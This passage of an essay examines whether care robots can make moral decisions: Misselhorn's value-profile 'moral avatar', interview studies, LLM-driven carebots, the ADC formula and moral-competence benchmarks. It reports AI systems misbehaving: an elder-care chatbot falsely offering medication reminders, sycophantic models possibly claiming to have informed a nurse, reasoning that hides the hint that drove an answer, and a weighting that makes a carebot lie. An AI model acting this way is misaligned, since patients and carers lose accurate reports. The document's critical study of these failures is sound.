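The researchers then write scenarios in which the values conflict. One question is how long the system should wait before it disturbs someone who isn't moving. Another is whether it should constantly record her medical readings and send them to a hospital. Someone who worries about her health might welcome the interruptions and the monitoring, while someone else might not even want the system connected to the internet.

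Next, programmers must turn the scenarios into algorithms. Misselhorn gives this step two sentences, though it is probably the hardest. The system has to recognise from its sensors that a situation in the bedroom involves a conflict between health and autonomy, and the interviews won't help it do that.

The system starts with a training phase in the user's home. It presents the scenarios, most simply as text on a screen, and the user chooses what it should do in each. From her answers it builds a profile of which values she holds and how she ranks them. It could instead infer the profile by watching how she behaves, but Misselhorn points out that this might invade her privacy before the system had found out whether she minded. Misselhorn's earlier suggestion that emotion-recognition software might one day classify the user's reactions seems open to the same objection.

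The system keeps learning after the training phase. The user can tell it that a decision was wrong and can override it at any time. The system also checks whether it is working properly, reports to her regularly, and switches itself off if it has become unsafe. Misselhorn calls the ideal result a "moral avatar", a representation or extension of the user's moral character. She thinks it might protect the user's autonomy better than relatives or human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own views.

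She intends the system only for people who are physically frail but mentally able to make basic decisions about their lives, and who want to stay at home. It is not meant for care homes. She also would not apply the idea to self-driving cars, because a car's decisions affect many people besides its owner.

### Two people lying still

Misselhorn describes how users with different profiles would get different treatment but gives no formula, so the rule and the numbers in this example are invented.

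Ruth and Karl live alone in similar flats. One afternoon, each has been lying on the bed without moving for forty minutes. Suppose that 4% of people in this situation need help, that an unnecessary interruption counts as a loss of 1, and that *w* is the value of reaching someone who needs help. The system speaks to the user when *p* × *w* is greater than 1, where *p* is the probability that something is wrong.

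During training, the system showed Ruth and Karl cases of people lying still, with different risks that the person needed help. Ruth wanted it to speak even at a risk of one in 50, so her *w* is above 50. Karl wanted it to speak at a risk of one in 10 but not at one in 20, so his *w* is between 10 and 20.

At forty minutes, *p* × *w* is more than 2 for Ruth, and the system asks her whether she is all right. For Karl it is at most 0.8, and the system does not speak to him. If the risk has risen to 12% after ninety minutes, his *p* × *w* is above 1.2, and the system speaks to him as well.

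Suppose neither of them answers, the risk for each is then 60%, and both consider a neighbour letting herself in ten times as intrusive as a question. Calling the neighbour therefore requires a result above 10. Ruth's is above 30, so the system makes the call. Karl's is somewhere between 6 and 12, so his training answers don't show whether he would want the neighbour called. The system could have asked him about more scenarios beforehand. Otherwise it needs a default, and whoever sets that default decides for Karl when he can't decide for himself.

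The right to override helps less here than it seems to. Misselhorn uses it to answer the worry that people give up part of their autonomy when they delegate moral decisions to a machine. She argues that the avatar decides only where the user can't, and that the user can always correct it. But while Karl can wake up and call off the neighbour if he is only dozing, he can't overrule a decision to wait if he is unconscious. A profile that makes the system too quiet is therefore more dangerous than one that makes it too intrusive.

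Continued learning could make this worse. When the risk is 4%, 24 out of 25 interruptions are unnecessary. Ruth may well snap at the system when it wakes her from a nap. If it treats every complaint as a correction, her *w* will fall until the system hardly speaks to her, even though she may still want somebody to find her. Misselhorn says her own design should not collapse into "a mere preference maximizer". To avoid that, the system would have to distinguish Ruth's values from her irritation, perhaps by asking her about the interruptions later in the day.

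### What people in one nursing home wanted

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed people much as Misselhorn's first step requires, but about a robot for a nursing home. They recruited 23 people at one Swiss home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The planned robot would find a resident, remind her of a therapy appointment and walk with her to the therapy room. The interviewers first asked open questions about what mattered in each of the robot's six tasks. They then laid out cards with 14 values and asked each person to choose the three most important for each task.

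When a resident refuses therapy, her autonomy conflicts with care, which here means getting her to a treatment that would do her good. All five groups put autonomy first, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting the refusal. One relative said it "should motivate but not decide". MedEthEx recommends something similar when a decision is not fully autonomous, but these groups wanted the robot to try to motivate the resident regardless of her reasons.

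Caregivers were less willing to defer to a resident who wanted to walk back from therapy alone. One caregiver explained that some residents can't judge the danger and staff may then be unable to find them, so safety comes first. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate with the resident, accept her decision and notify the staff. The staff can still stop her, so this approach mostly passes the conflict to them instead of resolving it.

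Participants mentioned autonomy much less often than competence, individuality, trust or safety. Turning these counts into weights would be a mistake, because people can want a value to prevail when it is at stake even if they rarely mention it. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused therapy, whereas safety mattered during the whole journey.

The interviews support Misselhorn in two ways. Eight of the 22 values that emerged were not on the researchers' cards, including individuality, the second most frequently mentioned. A list drawn up only from the literature would have missed them. The residents also differed. One was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another insisted that it must not enter without permission, so no single rule about entering would have suited everyone. With only five residents from one home, the study can't show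 how common such differences are.

Zhong and Schmiedel also describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, who gave caregivers and medical staff two dilemmas. The two groups reached similar decisions about an old person who ignores a robot's medication reminders. They disagreed about a bathroom camera that detects falls. The medical staff wanted the filming to stop as soon as the person asked, but the caregivers thought they needed the filming to do their job. If this pattern holds generally, the Andersons chose one of the easier problems in care, and Misselhorn is right that their method will not extend to all the others.

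### Whose criteria these are

The designers choose the framework, the people they interview supply the values in it, and Ruth ranks those values. The system then uses her ranking to decide what to do on a particular afternoon. Users of the chess program in Misselhorn's comparison, by contrast, have no say in what counts as winning.

Misselhorn counts the system as one of her functional moral agents, which are moral only relative to human practice. In 2019 she argued that it meets three criteria for agency proposed by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders: it interacts with its user, starts actions without an outside prompt, and adapts. A thermostat that learns when its owner comes home also meets these criteria, so whatever is moral about the system must come from the considerations it works with.

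Misselhorn considers the inability to question norms a strength in a care device, because a system that could question its moral decisions, or even choose immoral ones, would put the user at severe risk. This is persuasive on safety grounds. Karl arranged his care on the understanding that nobody would fuss over him. He would have reason to be alarmed if the machine overrode that preference, particularly as he might be too frail to stop it. But someone else has to notice any flaws in his ranking if the machine never questions it.

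### Users whose wishes do harm

If the system only acts on the user's own ranking of values, one could object that it serves her preferences without making a moral judgment, just as a hotel does when it remembers which pillow a guest likes.

The comparison overlooks that whether it is right to disturb Ruth depends partly on how much she minds. When a patient can't speak, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, and a conscientious relative sets aside her own wishes and answers from what she knows of his. We don't usually say that she has avoided moral judgment. A system that gives weight to a user's wishes can therefore be using a moral criterion. To find out whether it uses any others, we need a case where it ought to resist the user's wishes.

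Suppose a man called Arthur tells the system during training never to call anyone, however long he lies still. If he says this because he has always looked after himself and accepts the risk, the system should probably do as he says, even if he dies sooner as a result. Misselhorn rejects as patronising the view that old people who value their independence have misunderstood what matters in care.

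But Arthur may instead say it because he thinks he is a burden and not worth a neighbour's trouble. This is an adaptive preference, and the design has little protection against it. The ethicists in the focus groups might correct such a view while helping to draw up the general list of values, but they will not be there when Arthur ranks the values. He ranks health last, as the independent man would. The profile records his ranking but not his reasons, so the system treats both men alike. A good nurse would ask Arthur why he wanted nobody to come, and his answer might worry her enough to raise it with him again.

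A designer could ask for reasons in additional scenarios, or set a minimum below which health can't fall. The capabilities approach gives some guidance about the minimum. Its criterion is whether Arthur can get help, not whether he accepts it. The system could therefore always ask him if he wanted somebody to come, but would not send for anyone if he clearly refused. If he didn't answer, the designer would again have to choose a default.

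Wishes that harm other people are a clearer test. Suppose that Arthur suspects his home help of stealing and wants the system to film her secretly while she changes her clothes for work. His profile ranks his own privacy low and doesn't include hers. Misselhorn leaves relatives and caregivers out of the profile because the person who needs care should, in her view, decide which values govern his home. That is reasonable for deciding how long Arthur may lie still, but it gives the system no reason to refuse to film his home help.

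In criticising the Utilibot, Misselhorn writes that a care system should disregard any user preference that involves offending or injuring other people or animals. Her own design needs the same restriction, and the user must not be able to override it. The relatives in Zhong and Schmiedel's study had a milder version of the home help's complaint. They did not want the robot to have information about the family, because a resident's conversations with it might reveal things the relatives had a right to keep private.

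It also matters how the designer adds the restriction. A flat ban on secret filming would make the machine refuse Arthur's request, but the machine would no more take account of the home help's interests than a reminder device with a one-hour rule takes account of its user's. If the system instead stored a value for harm to other people and compared it with what Arthur wanted, it could also handle requests its designer had not foreseen, such as playing loud music at three in the morning with a baby next door. It would then do more than mirror Arthur, because it would act against his wishes for the sake of someone else's interests.

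If somebody built Misselhorn's system with such a safeguard for other people, it would meet the representation reading but not the understanding reading.

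## A conversational care robot run by a language model

Misselhorn's system would learn a woman's values from her answers to prepared scenarios. Some newer care robots can talk to her instead, because they run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue any text it receives. Such a robot can respond to nearly anything a patient says, including things its designers never thought of. But nobody has given it a score for harm or a rule for settling conflicts between duties, so it is much harder to find out what its moral answers depend on.

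### Sava and similar robots

A team at North Carolina State University tried out a robot called Sava with 11 older adults and 9 family care partners. Sava is a Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics that is about 1.2 metres tall. Respess, Blalock, Lobaton and colleagues write in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that they trained it to help with conversation and emotional support. They are interested in people with mild cognitive impairment, whose mental abilities have declined more than age normally explains. Nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have the condition.

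The participants cared most about compatibility and the quality of social interaction. Nearly all thought such a robot would be a valuable companion for lonely old people, and one called it an "emotional support robot". Many also worried that it would use patronising or infantilising language.

Respess and colleagues only outline these results and describe the full study as forthcoming. The pilot had 20 participants and shows what some people think of a talking robot, but not whether it makes anyone less lonely. The team doesn't describe Sava handling medicine or choosing between patients, and doesn't name the software behind its conversation. They note that Pepper can work with many language models, and they want any model in a carebot to run locally and offline so that outsiders can't access the user's data.

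The worry about patronising language is a moral one. The Andersons had a similar complaint about the reminder robot that lectured a woman on her pills. But their own robots only score actions such as reminding and notifying, so a reminder gets the same score whether the robot is polite to the patient or patronises her. A robot run by a language model can say anything, so much of what is right or wrong in its behaviour depends on how it words things.

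Other teams have built robots of this kind. Satake and colleagues (2026) let 17 older people in London try a companion robot with a language model, and sent one home for a week with each of 8 patients in Osaka who had mild cognitive impairment. They studied whether people would accept the robot, not whether it relieved loneliness. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) covers several more, including Grace, a voice assistant that combines written rules with a language model, and EBO, a robot that tells stories using ChatGPT. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) describes software for running Pepper on a language model. Intuition Robotics added generative AI to its tabletop companion, ElliQ, in 2024. In *Building a Companion*, Berlinger and colleagues (2026) examine how the values of ElliQ's developers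 have changed, though the company's chief executive is a co-author.

*Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* (2024) describes a test of a commercial elder-care app on a Pepper robot. The app offered exercises, games and a conversation mode that sent the user's words to ChatGPT and spoke the reply. In conversation, the robot said it could remind people to take their medicine, and offered to do so without being asked. It had no such function, so a user who relied on the offer would not have been reminded.

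### How a language model produces a moral answer

A developer first trains the model to predict text. The training program gives it a passage, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the right token more probable. The text includes nursing manuals, novels, court judgments and arguments between daughters and their elderly mothers. The model learns from these how people talk about refusing medicine and what they usually consider acceptable, though nobody has labelled any passage as a case about autonomy.

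The developer then trains it further on human judgements of its answers. Typically, people compare two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training shifts the language model towards answers the second model rates highly. Some developers also use written standards. Anthropic has had its Claude models criticise and revise their own answers using a list of principles it calls a constitution, and then trained them on the results.

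When the patient speaks, the software combines the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps a medication schedule into one text. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Suppose the answer so far is "I'll leave it for now, but I'd like to". The model might give "ask" a probability of 50%, "call" 30% and "remind" 10%. Software often picks tokens at random, weighted by these probabilities, so the robot could ask a patient a question on Monday and phone her nurse on Tuesday, even if the text was the same both days.

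Many recent models generate a passage of reasoning before the answer, and this reasoning influences the answer. If the developer has provided a command for notifying a nurse, the model can also generate that command, and other software carries it out.

The model never has to consult a separate list of duties. Any written principles affected its weights during training, mixed in with everything else it learned. An engineer who wanted to know why EthEl emailed a doctor could look up the row of bounds that the scores had met, but a language model has no such row.

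The model may still represent moral concepts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to concepts such as deception and flattery. When they strengthened the pattern for flattery, the model flattered its user. So a concept can correspond to an identifiable pattern in the network, and that pattern can affect the output. But this falls far short of showing that weighing a pattern for the patient's wish against one for harm determines what a robot does about her pill.

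### The refused dose in conversation

The robot brings the old woman her blood pressure tablet. She says she won't take it tonight because the last few made her dizzy and she is afraid of falling on the way to the bathroom.

EthEl could not have taken her dizziness into account and would eventually have emailed the doctor. A language model has learned from many texts that connect these drugs with dizziness, and dizziness with falls. A robot run by one would probably ask when the dizziness began, suggest that she stay sitting down, and offer to call the nurse or a pharmacist before she decides. This is a good response, close to what a human nurse would do.

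The robot can also respond differently depending on why a patient refuses a drug. If she had heard a false rumour about the drug, the robot could correct it. If she objected on religious grounds, it could check that she knew the risk and leave the decision to her. MedEthEx could distinguish these refusals only after a health worker had judged how autonomous each one was. A language model makes a judgement of this kind itself as it answers, without stating it.

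Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people comparing answers sometimes prefer one that agrees with the user over a correct one. A robot whose model was trained on such preferences may tell the woman that missing one tablet is fine because that is what she seems to want to hear. It may also tell her that it has informed the nurse when the model never generated the command to do so, much as the elder-care app promised reminders it couldn't give.

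If a tester changed the drug, the robot would probably let the matter drop when the woman refused a vitamin and insist more when she refused a heart drug. It would do better on this test than the Andersons' eldercare robot, which gave a refusal the same scores whatever the medicine was. But it could pass just because people write more urgently about heart drugs than about vitamins. To find out whether the stakes themselves affect its answer, the tester would also have to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the woman's name or the order of her sentences, and see whether the answer stays the same.

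### Why the Sava team wants a written moral model

Respess and colleagues think a robot in someone's home must do more than converse. It may have to tell an intruder from a neighbour who heard a fall, or judge whether a person who talks of harming herself is serious. Two people may give it conflicting orders. It may need to give out medicine that the patient hasn't asked for. Because nobody can follow the logic of a large network, they want to add "transparent ethical guidance functions" that specify the correct course of action.

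Mild cognitive impairment makes these decisions harder. MedEthEx and Misselhorn's system both assume that the patient can decide for herself. Someone with this condition may be competent to refuse a vitamin but not fully understand what will happen if she stops taking her heart drug. A robot caring for her has to judge her ability to make each decision, often from the conversation alone.

The team proposes using the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model for the guidance function. The philosopher Veljko Dubljević and colleagues developed it to describe how people make moral judgements. According to the model, people consider the character and intention of the person acting (the agent), what that person does (the deed), and what results (the consequence). These components correspond to three traditions in ethics: virtue ethics (character), deontology (duties and rights), and consequentialism (results).

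In *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* (2022), Pflanzer, Traylor and colleagues turn the model into a formula that a program could use:

*M* = *A* × *W*<sub>A</sub> + *D* × *W*<sub>D</sub> + *C* × *W*<sub>C</sub>

The machine rates the agent (*A*), deed (*D*) and consequence (*C*) from 1 to 5. A programmer or user sets the three weights, which add up to 1. The option whose total *M* is closest to 5 is the most desirable.

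In their worked example, a rescue robot in a collapsed building finds a conscious man whose leg is trapped and an unconscious person with a head wound. The robot has not detected two more victims deeper in the wreckage.

| What the robot does | *A* | *D* | *C* | *M* with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | *M* with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amputates without consent and takes both people out | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
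| Amputates with consent, obeys the man's order to leave, and takes both out | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Amputates with consent, disobeys his order, searches on and saves all four | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

The robot should therefore keep searching, according to the formula. However, the rating of 5 for saving everybody depends on knowing how the search will turn out. Pflanzer and colleagues accept that a robot would have to predict the consequences, which makes the weights matter a great deal. Suppose that continuing the search while two injured people wait for the robot gets a 5 if all four survive and a 1 if the building collapses first. Continuing then beats leaving as long as the risk of collapse is below 31% if consequences have a weight of 0.4, or below about 42% if they have a weight of 0.6.

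The ratings for the deed are odder. Cutting off a man's leg gets a 4 whether or not he has agreed to it, though many people would consider consent the most important moral fact about that deed. Pflanzer and colleagues say that their ratings are arbitrary and only illustrate the arithmetic, but then the difficult part of the judgement is producing the ratings, which the formula doesn't do.

The formula also departs from the ADC model, in which a moral judgement is positive if all three components are positive and negative if any of them is negative. The formula is a weighted sum, so a good consequence can make up for a terrible deed. With the second set of weights, an option with the best possible agent and consequence and the worst possible deed would get 1 + 0.2 + 3 = 4.2, more than the total for obeying the man and leaving.

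### The nurse who lies to a demanding patient

NC State's *Mathematical Formula Tackles Complex Moral Decision-Making in AI*, the press release for the paper, gives an example closer to care, in which a carebot has two patients. One is unconscious and needs help urgently, while the other is in less danger but demands to be treated first. The release also describes a nurse who lies to an obnoxiously demanding patient so that she can attend to someone in greater need. It suggests that most people would find her lie acceptable.

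The release includes no ratings for this case, so the ones below are invented. The robot can treat the unconscious patient first and tell the man the truth, which leads to an argument and some delay. It can treat the unconscious patient first but falsely tell the man that a doctor is already on the way to him, which quiets him. Or it can give in and treat the man first.

| What the carebot does | *A* | *D* | *C* | *M* with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | *M* with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
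|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the unconscious patient first and tells the truth | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Treats the unconscious patient first and lies | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Treats the demanding man first | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Giving in does worst under both sets of weights, but whether the robot lies depends on which set somebody chose. That may be acceptable if a hospital has thought about it, but a manager who gave consequences more weight so that the robot would save more lives might not realise that she had also made it more likely to lie.

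According to the release, agent, deed and consequence interact. Lying is bad, but less so when a nurse does it to help someone in urgent need. They can't interact in a weighted sum, because a given rating for a lie lowers the total by the same amount however good the reason for lying. To allow for the interaction, the machine would have to rate the lie itself more leniently in this situation, so it would make the moral judgement before applying the formula.

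NC State also asks whether a carebot should treat an unconscious patient who can't consent. Doctors normally do so in an emergency, unless they know the patient would have refused. The formula could take account of the patient's earlier wishes only through the rating for the deed, and only if the robot could find out what they were.

NC State explains the agent component as who is acting and what they are trying to accomplish. This is harder to apply to the robot itself. Sava has no character in the ordinary sense, and Pflanzer and colleagues rate their rescue robot's character partly by whether it obeyed orders, which is a deed. The component makes more sense when the robot has to judge people. A stranger who wants to be let in because he heard a fall may make exactly the same request as one who wants to steal, and only their intentions differ.

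### Putting the model into deontic logic

Respess and colleagues would use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to build the ADC model into a robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists the notions this logic deals with, such as obligatory, permissible and forbidden. In the usual notation, O*p* means that *p* ought to be so, and the other two notions are defined from it. An action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permissible if it isn't forbidden.

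For a refused pill, a designer might write these rules:

- If a competent patient has refused a drug, it is forbidden to give it to her secretly.
- If missing the drug could do her serious harm, it is obligatory to tell the nurse.
- If missing it could do her no serious harm, it is forbidden to tell anyone about her refusal.

When the woman refuses her heart drug, the robot must tell the nurse and must not crush the pill into her tea. It may ask her why she refuses, because no rule forbids that. When she refuses a vitamin, it must not tell anyone. These rules are an illustration and not the team's own, but they show an advantage over the formula, because no total, however high, can override a prohibition. The ban on secret medication would therefore protect the patient much as the Full autonomy rule did in MedEthEx.

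NC State's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically* describes a 2025 paper by Daniel Shussett and Dubljević that expresses the ADC model in this logic. Shussett says the logic lets a system distinguish legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. For example, a traffic system should give a green light to an ambulance but not to a driver who has put flashing lights on his car.

Logic is less help when obligations conflict. Suppose both patients need treatment at once, so the robot ought to treat the first now and ought to treat the second now. In standard deontic logic, it follows that the robot ought to treat both now. But it has only one pair of arms, and on the usual assumption nobody can have an obligation to do the impossible, so the rules contradict each other. The designer can infer from this that something is wrong with the rules, but not which patient should go first.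 She could add a rule that the action with the highest ADC score is obligatory, but then the ratings and weights would still determine which patient the robot treats first.

So far, nobody has reported a version of Sava that uses the ADC model. The team has built Sava and tried it out as a conversational robot, and it has published the ADC formula with hypothetical examples, along with the version in deontic logic. Shussett says the next step is testing in simulation, followed by real settings if those tests go well. Respess and colleagues write only that guidance functions of this kind would "arguably" equip a robot like Sava to make such decisions.

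Anyone who combines the two has to decide where the options and ratings will come from. Respess and colleagues write that the model can generate a solution, but according to Pflanzer and colleagues the formula can only evaluate solutions proposed by something else. A language model would be good at proposing solutions. It could also rate them, but then the ratings would come from the same network whose logic nobody can follow, and only the addition would be transparent. If people set the ratings beforehand, everyone could inspect them, but the robot would again have no rating for the dizziness that nobody had foreseen.

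Even so, a written layer of moral ratings over a language model would be useful. The robot could record that it rated a lie at 2 and an hour's delay at 3, and a nurse who read the record could object to either figure. If the language model simply answered, she would have no such figures to object to.

### Right answers and the reasons for them

Whether a care robot needs such a layer depends on how good language models are at moral reasoning without it. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, the ability to give morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, the ability to give them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB, co-author Joshua May's university, the researchers think proof of competence is probably the best evidence that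 a model will keep performing well at scale. A robot that leaves the woman alone because missing a vitamin doesn't matter should also handle the next unimportant pill correctly. But if it leaves her alone because many conversations in its training data went that way, nobody knows what it will do in a conversation unlike any of them.

Haas and colleagues see three difficulties in testing for competence. A model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without anything stable behind it, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations at once, including non-moral ones. And when people all over the world use a model, their moral outlooks differ, so it isn't obvious what standard to hold the model to.

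They want both adversarial tests, designed to expose a model's failures, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of competence. In an adversarial test for a care robot, a man might ask the robot to hide his pills in his yoghurt because he hates the sight of them. This closely resembles secret medication, but he knows about it and has asked for it. A model that relied on surface features would refuse. A confirmatory test could increase the harm of a missed dose step by step and check that the robot becomes more insistent.

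Most earlier tests were easier than this. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) complain that those tests present ready-made scenarios with the moral features highlighted, check the verdict but not the reasoning, and rarely examine whether a model notices that it needs more information. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a similar complaint about tests that compare a model's verdicts with people's.

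Kilov and colleagues instead rated how well a model identifies the morally relevant features, weighs them, connects them to reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and recognises missing information. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the usual short scenarios, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. They then wrote scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and on these several of the models did significantly worse than people.

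The second experiment is much closer to an ordinary conversation in an old woman's flat. She may mention her dizziness once, between talking about her grandson's exams and complaining about the television, and the robot has to notice that it matters. In a test that begins with "a patient refuses her medicine because it makes her dizzy", the robot doesn't have to pick out that detail.

### MoReBench and its critics

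MoReBench, a larger test from 2025, is also meant to grade the reasoning. For each of its 1,000 moral scenarios, experts wrote criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid, more than 23,000 in all. In some scenarios the model advises a person, and in others it makes the decision itself. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics and programming predicted how well it did on the test, so a robot maker can't assume that a cleverer model will give better moral answers.

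*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that such studies overstate the models' weakness. A model answering an open question about a dilemma may leave out a consideration it would recognise as relevant, as a sensible person might when trying to be brief. The paper therefore had frontier models write criteria for a good analysis, as the human experts had done. The models' criteria covered between 83% and 89% of the considerations in the experts' criteria.

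Given this evidence from newer models, critics can no longer say that language models can't identify what matters in a moral case. But a patient who refuses her tablets grumbles about them rather than asking her robot to draw up marking criteria, so the robot has to raise the right consideration unprompted. The open answers that the reply calls unfair to the models may be a fairer test of a care robot, because they are what its user gets.

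The same paper describes the remaining problem as one of "missing 9s", meaning reliability. If a robot meets one refusal a day and handles 99% of them well, each user will see three or four bad responses a year, and 10,000 such robots will give about 100 a day. Human nurses also make mistakes, but 10,000 nurses are unlikely to share the same blind spot, as 10,000 copies of one model probably would.

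There is no agreed measure of how close the models are. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that benchmarks reach different conclusions about the models partly because each defines moral competence differently.

### When the wording changes the answer

A language model that answers one version of a moral question well may answer another version badly. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the advice of several models on 22 dilemmas with the decisions of 285 Americans. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the same choice to swap what "yes" and "no" meant.

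A caregiver could run into this bias without noticing. If she asked whether the robot should let her father skip his tablet, the answer would be no, and it would also be no if she asked whether the robot should press him to take it. A robot with both biases would tend to wait when a patient refused a drug, which is fine for a vitamin but could kill someone who needs a heart drug.

The models in this study date from 2024, and later ones may not have the same biases. But Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without the training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably produced the biases. Newer models have had more training of that general kind, so a developer would need to test them again.

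### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The Andersons' best argument for calling EthEl an ethical agent was that it could cite the principle that had produced its action. A language model can explain much better than EthEl, at length and kindly, why a competent woman may refuse a tablet. But its explanation is also generated text, and may not describe what determined its answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers added a hint to a question, for example that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning looked like an independent argument for the answer, although the hint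 had produced it. These questions were not about ethics, and both models are now old, but a care robot could go wrong in the same way. If a daughter remarked that her mother always makes a fuss, the robot might press the mother harder to take her medicine, then justify this by the importance of the drug without mentioning the remark.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) tested models on more than 600 versions of the trolley problem and sorted their reasons into those about duties and those about consequences. The models tended to appeal to duties in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but shifted noticeably towards consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. At least one of the two accounts must therefore be an incomplete description of how the model reached its answer.

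People's explanations of their moral judgements can be unreliable too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a school of moral psychology which holds that judgements usually start as quick, emotional intuitions, and a related theory that explicit reasons often follow straight after. A nurse may sense at once that she should leave a patient alone and work out why only when a colleague asks. A model's unreliable explanations therefore don't prove that it lacks moral competence, since the same argument would apply to nurses, but they are poor evidence that it has it. Moor's advice to judge a robot above all by its justifications works for EthEl, but a language model could justify its actions perfectly and we still wouldn't know whether it was morally competent.

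### What defenders and sceptics conclude

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* defends the models only against the claim that experiments have shown them to reason badly, and accepts that there are deep philosophical questions about performance and competence. It also notes that until recently most people thought a machine would need a moral theory written in code, or a method of moral learning that nobody had yet discovered. A program that could explain why a frightened woman's refusal deserves respect would have surprised the people who built MedEthEx.

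The sceptics differ on what language models lack. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that systems built on these models lack the prerequisites for holding any coherent set of values, and proposes testing for these before deciding which values a system should have. More training might supply the prerequisites. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a stronger sense of moral competence, reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. It holds that current models lack this competence, which a higher benchmark score would not give them.

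Respess (2026), a member of the Sava team, has his own doubts. In *Care Norms and Carebots*, he holds that the standards of good care grow out of particular relationships, in which the carer asks, listens and adjusts. He regards empathy as a felt recognition that both people are vulnerable, not just choosing the right emotion to display. He thinks robots may one day learn from their own dealings with the world, and suggests that human carers might take them on as apprentices, with no promise that they will ever care well. His doubts would apply equally to a Sava with the ADC model installed, because a formula would not give it that kind of relationship with the person it cares for.

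A language model will probably detect that the woman is dizzy, but nobody can yet show that this is why the robot stops pressing her. The ADC model could show exactly how a rating affected the decision, but the rating has to come from somewhere else. Without the ADC model, a robot run by a language model meets the behaviour reading in many test cases, but nobody has shown that it meets the representation reading. With the ADC model, it would meet the representation reading to the extent that the ratings stand for what matters to the patient. The robot does not meet the understanding reading in either version.

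## Robots and talking toys that look after children

Engineers have also built robots to mind children, who can't yet make many decisions for themselves. In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield describe several Japanese and South Korean models. PaPeRo, made by the electronics company NEC, sends pictures from the cameras in its eyes to a parent's phone. It locates each child using an ultrasonic sensor in a small pack the child wears. Other robots alert an adult when a child leaves a set area. The Sharkeys point out that a robot nanny is little use if a busy parent has to watch its pictures all day, so makers will want it to handle most situations alone.

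### Matches, doughnuts and building blocks

A robot with a map of the dangerous places in a home could warn a child who was climbing on the furniture in order to jump off it. It could go further and take matches out of her hands, stand between her and the fire, or hold her back. The Sharkeys admit that it would be hard to object to the robot stopping her if she was about to run into heavy traffic. They worry about whether anyone can trust the robot to recognise danger. They imagine one that takes away a child's doughnuts to prevent her from becoming obese, and fear a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

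The same robot might also do too little. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012), Sharkey and Sharkey argue that programmers can write rules for the dangers they anticipate, but will never anticipate enough of them. Their example is a child who piles up blocks to reach a window handle. A human carer will probably guess what the pile is for, but the robot may register only a child playing with blocks.

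Making the robot more cautious would not solve this. If it stopped every child who built a tower near a window, it would prevent some falls but also interrupt a lot of harmless play. The Sharkeys note that children need to explore to develop normally, and they think robots cannot balance that need against safety.

A robot would have to make a judgement even to frown at a child. In a well-known experiment, ten-month-old babies reached what looked like a sheer drop but was covered with a clear panel. They crawled on towards a toy if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked fearful. Engineers could give a robot a face that smiles and frowns, but the Sharkeys object that the robot would first have to predict what the child was about to do, and then judge whether that was sensible for that child in those circumstances.

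### The replies

The journal Interaction Studies (2010) printed the paper with commentaries. In their response, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010), Sharkey and Sharkey call it disappointing that few commentators discussed physical safety. Most wrote about the paper's main claim, that a child left almost entirely to a robot could suffer serious psychological harm.

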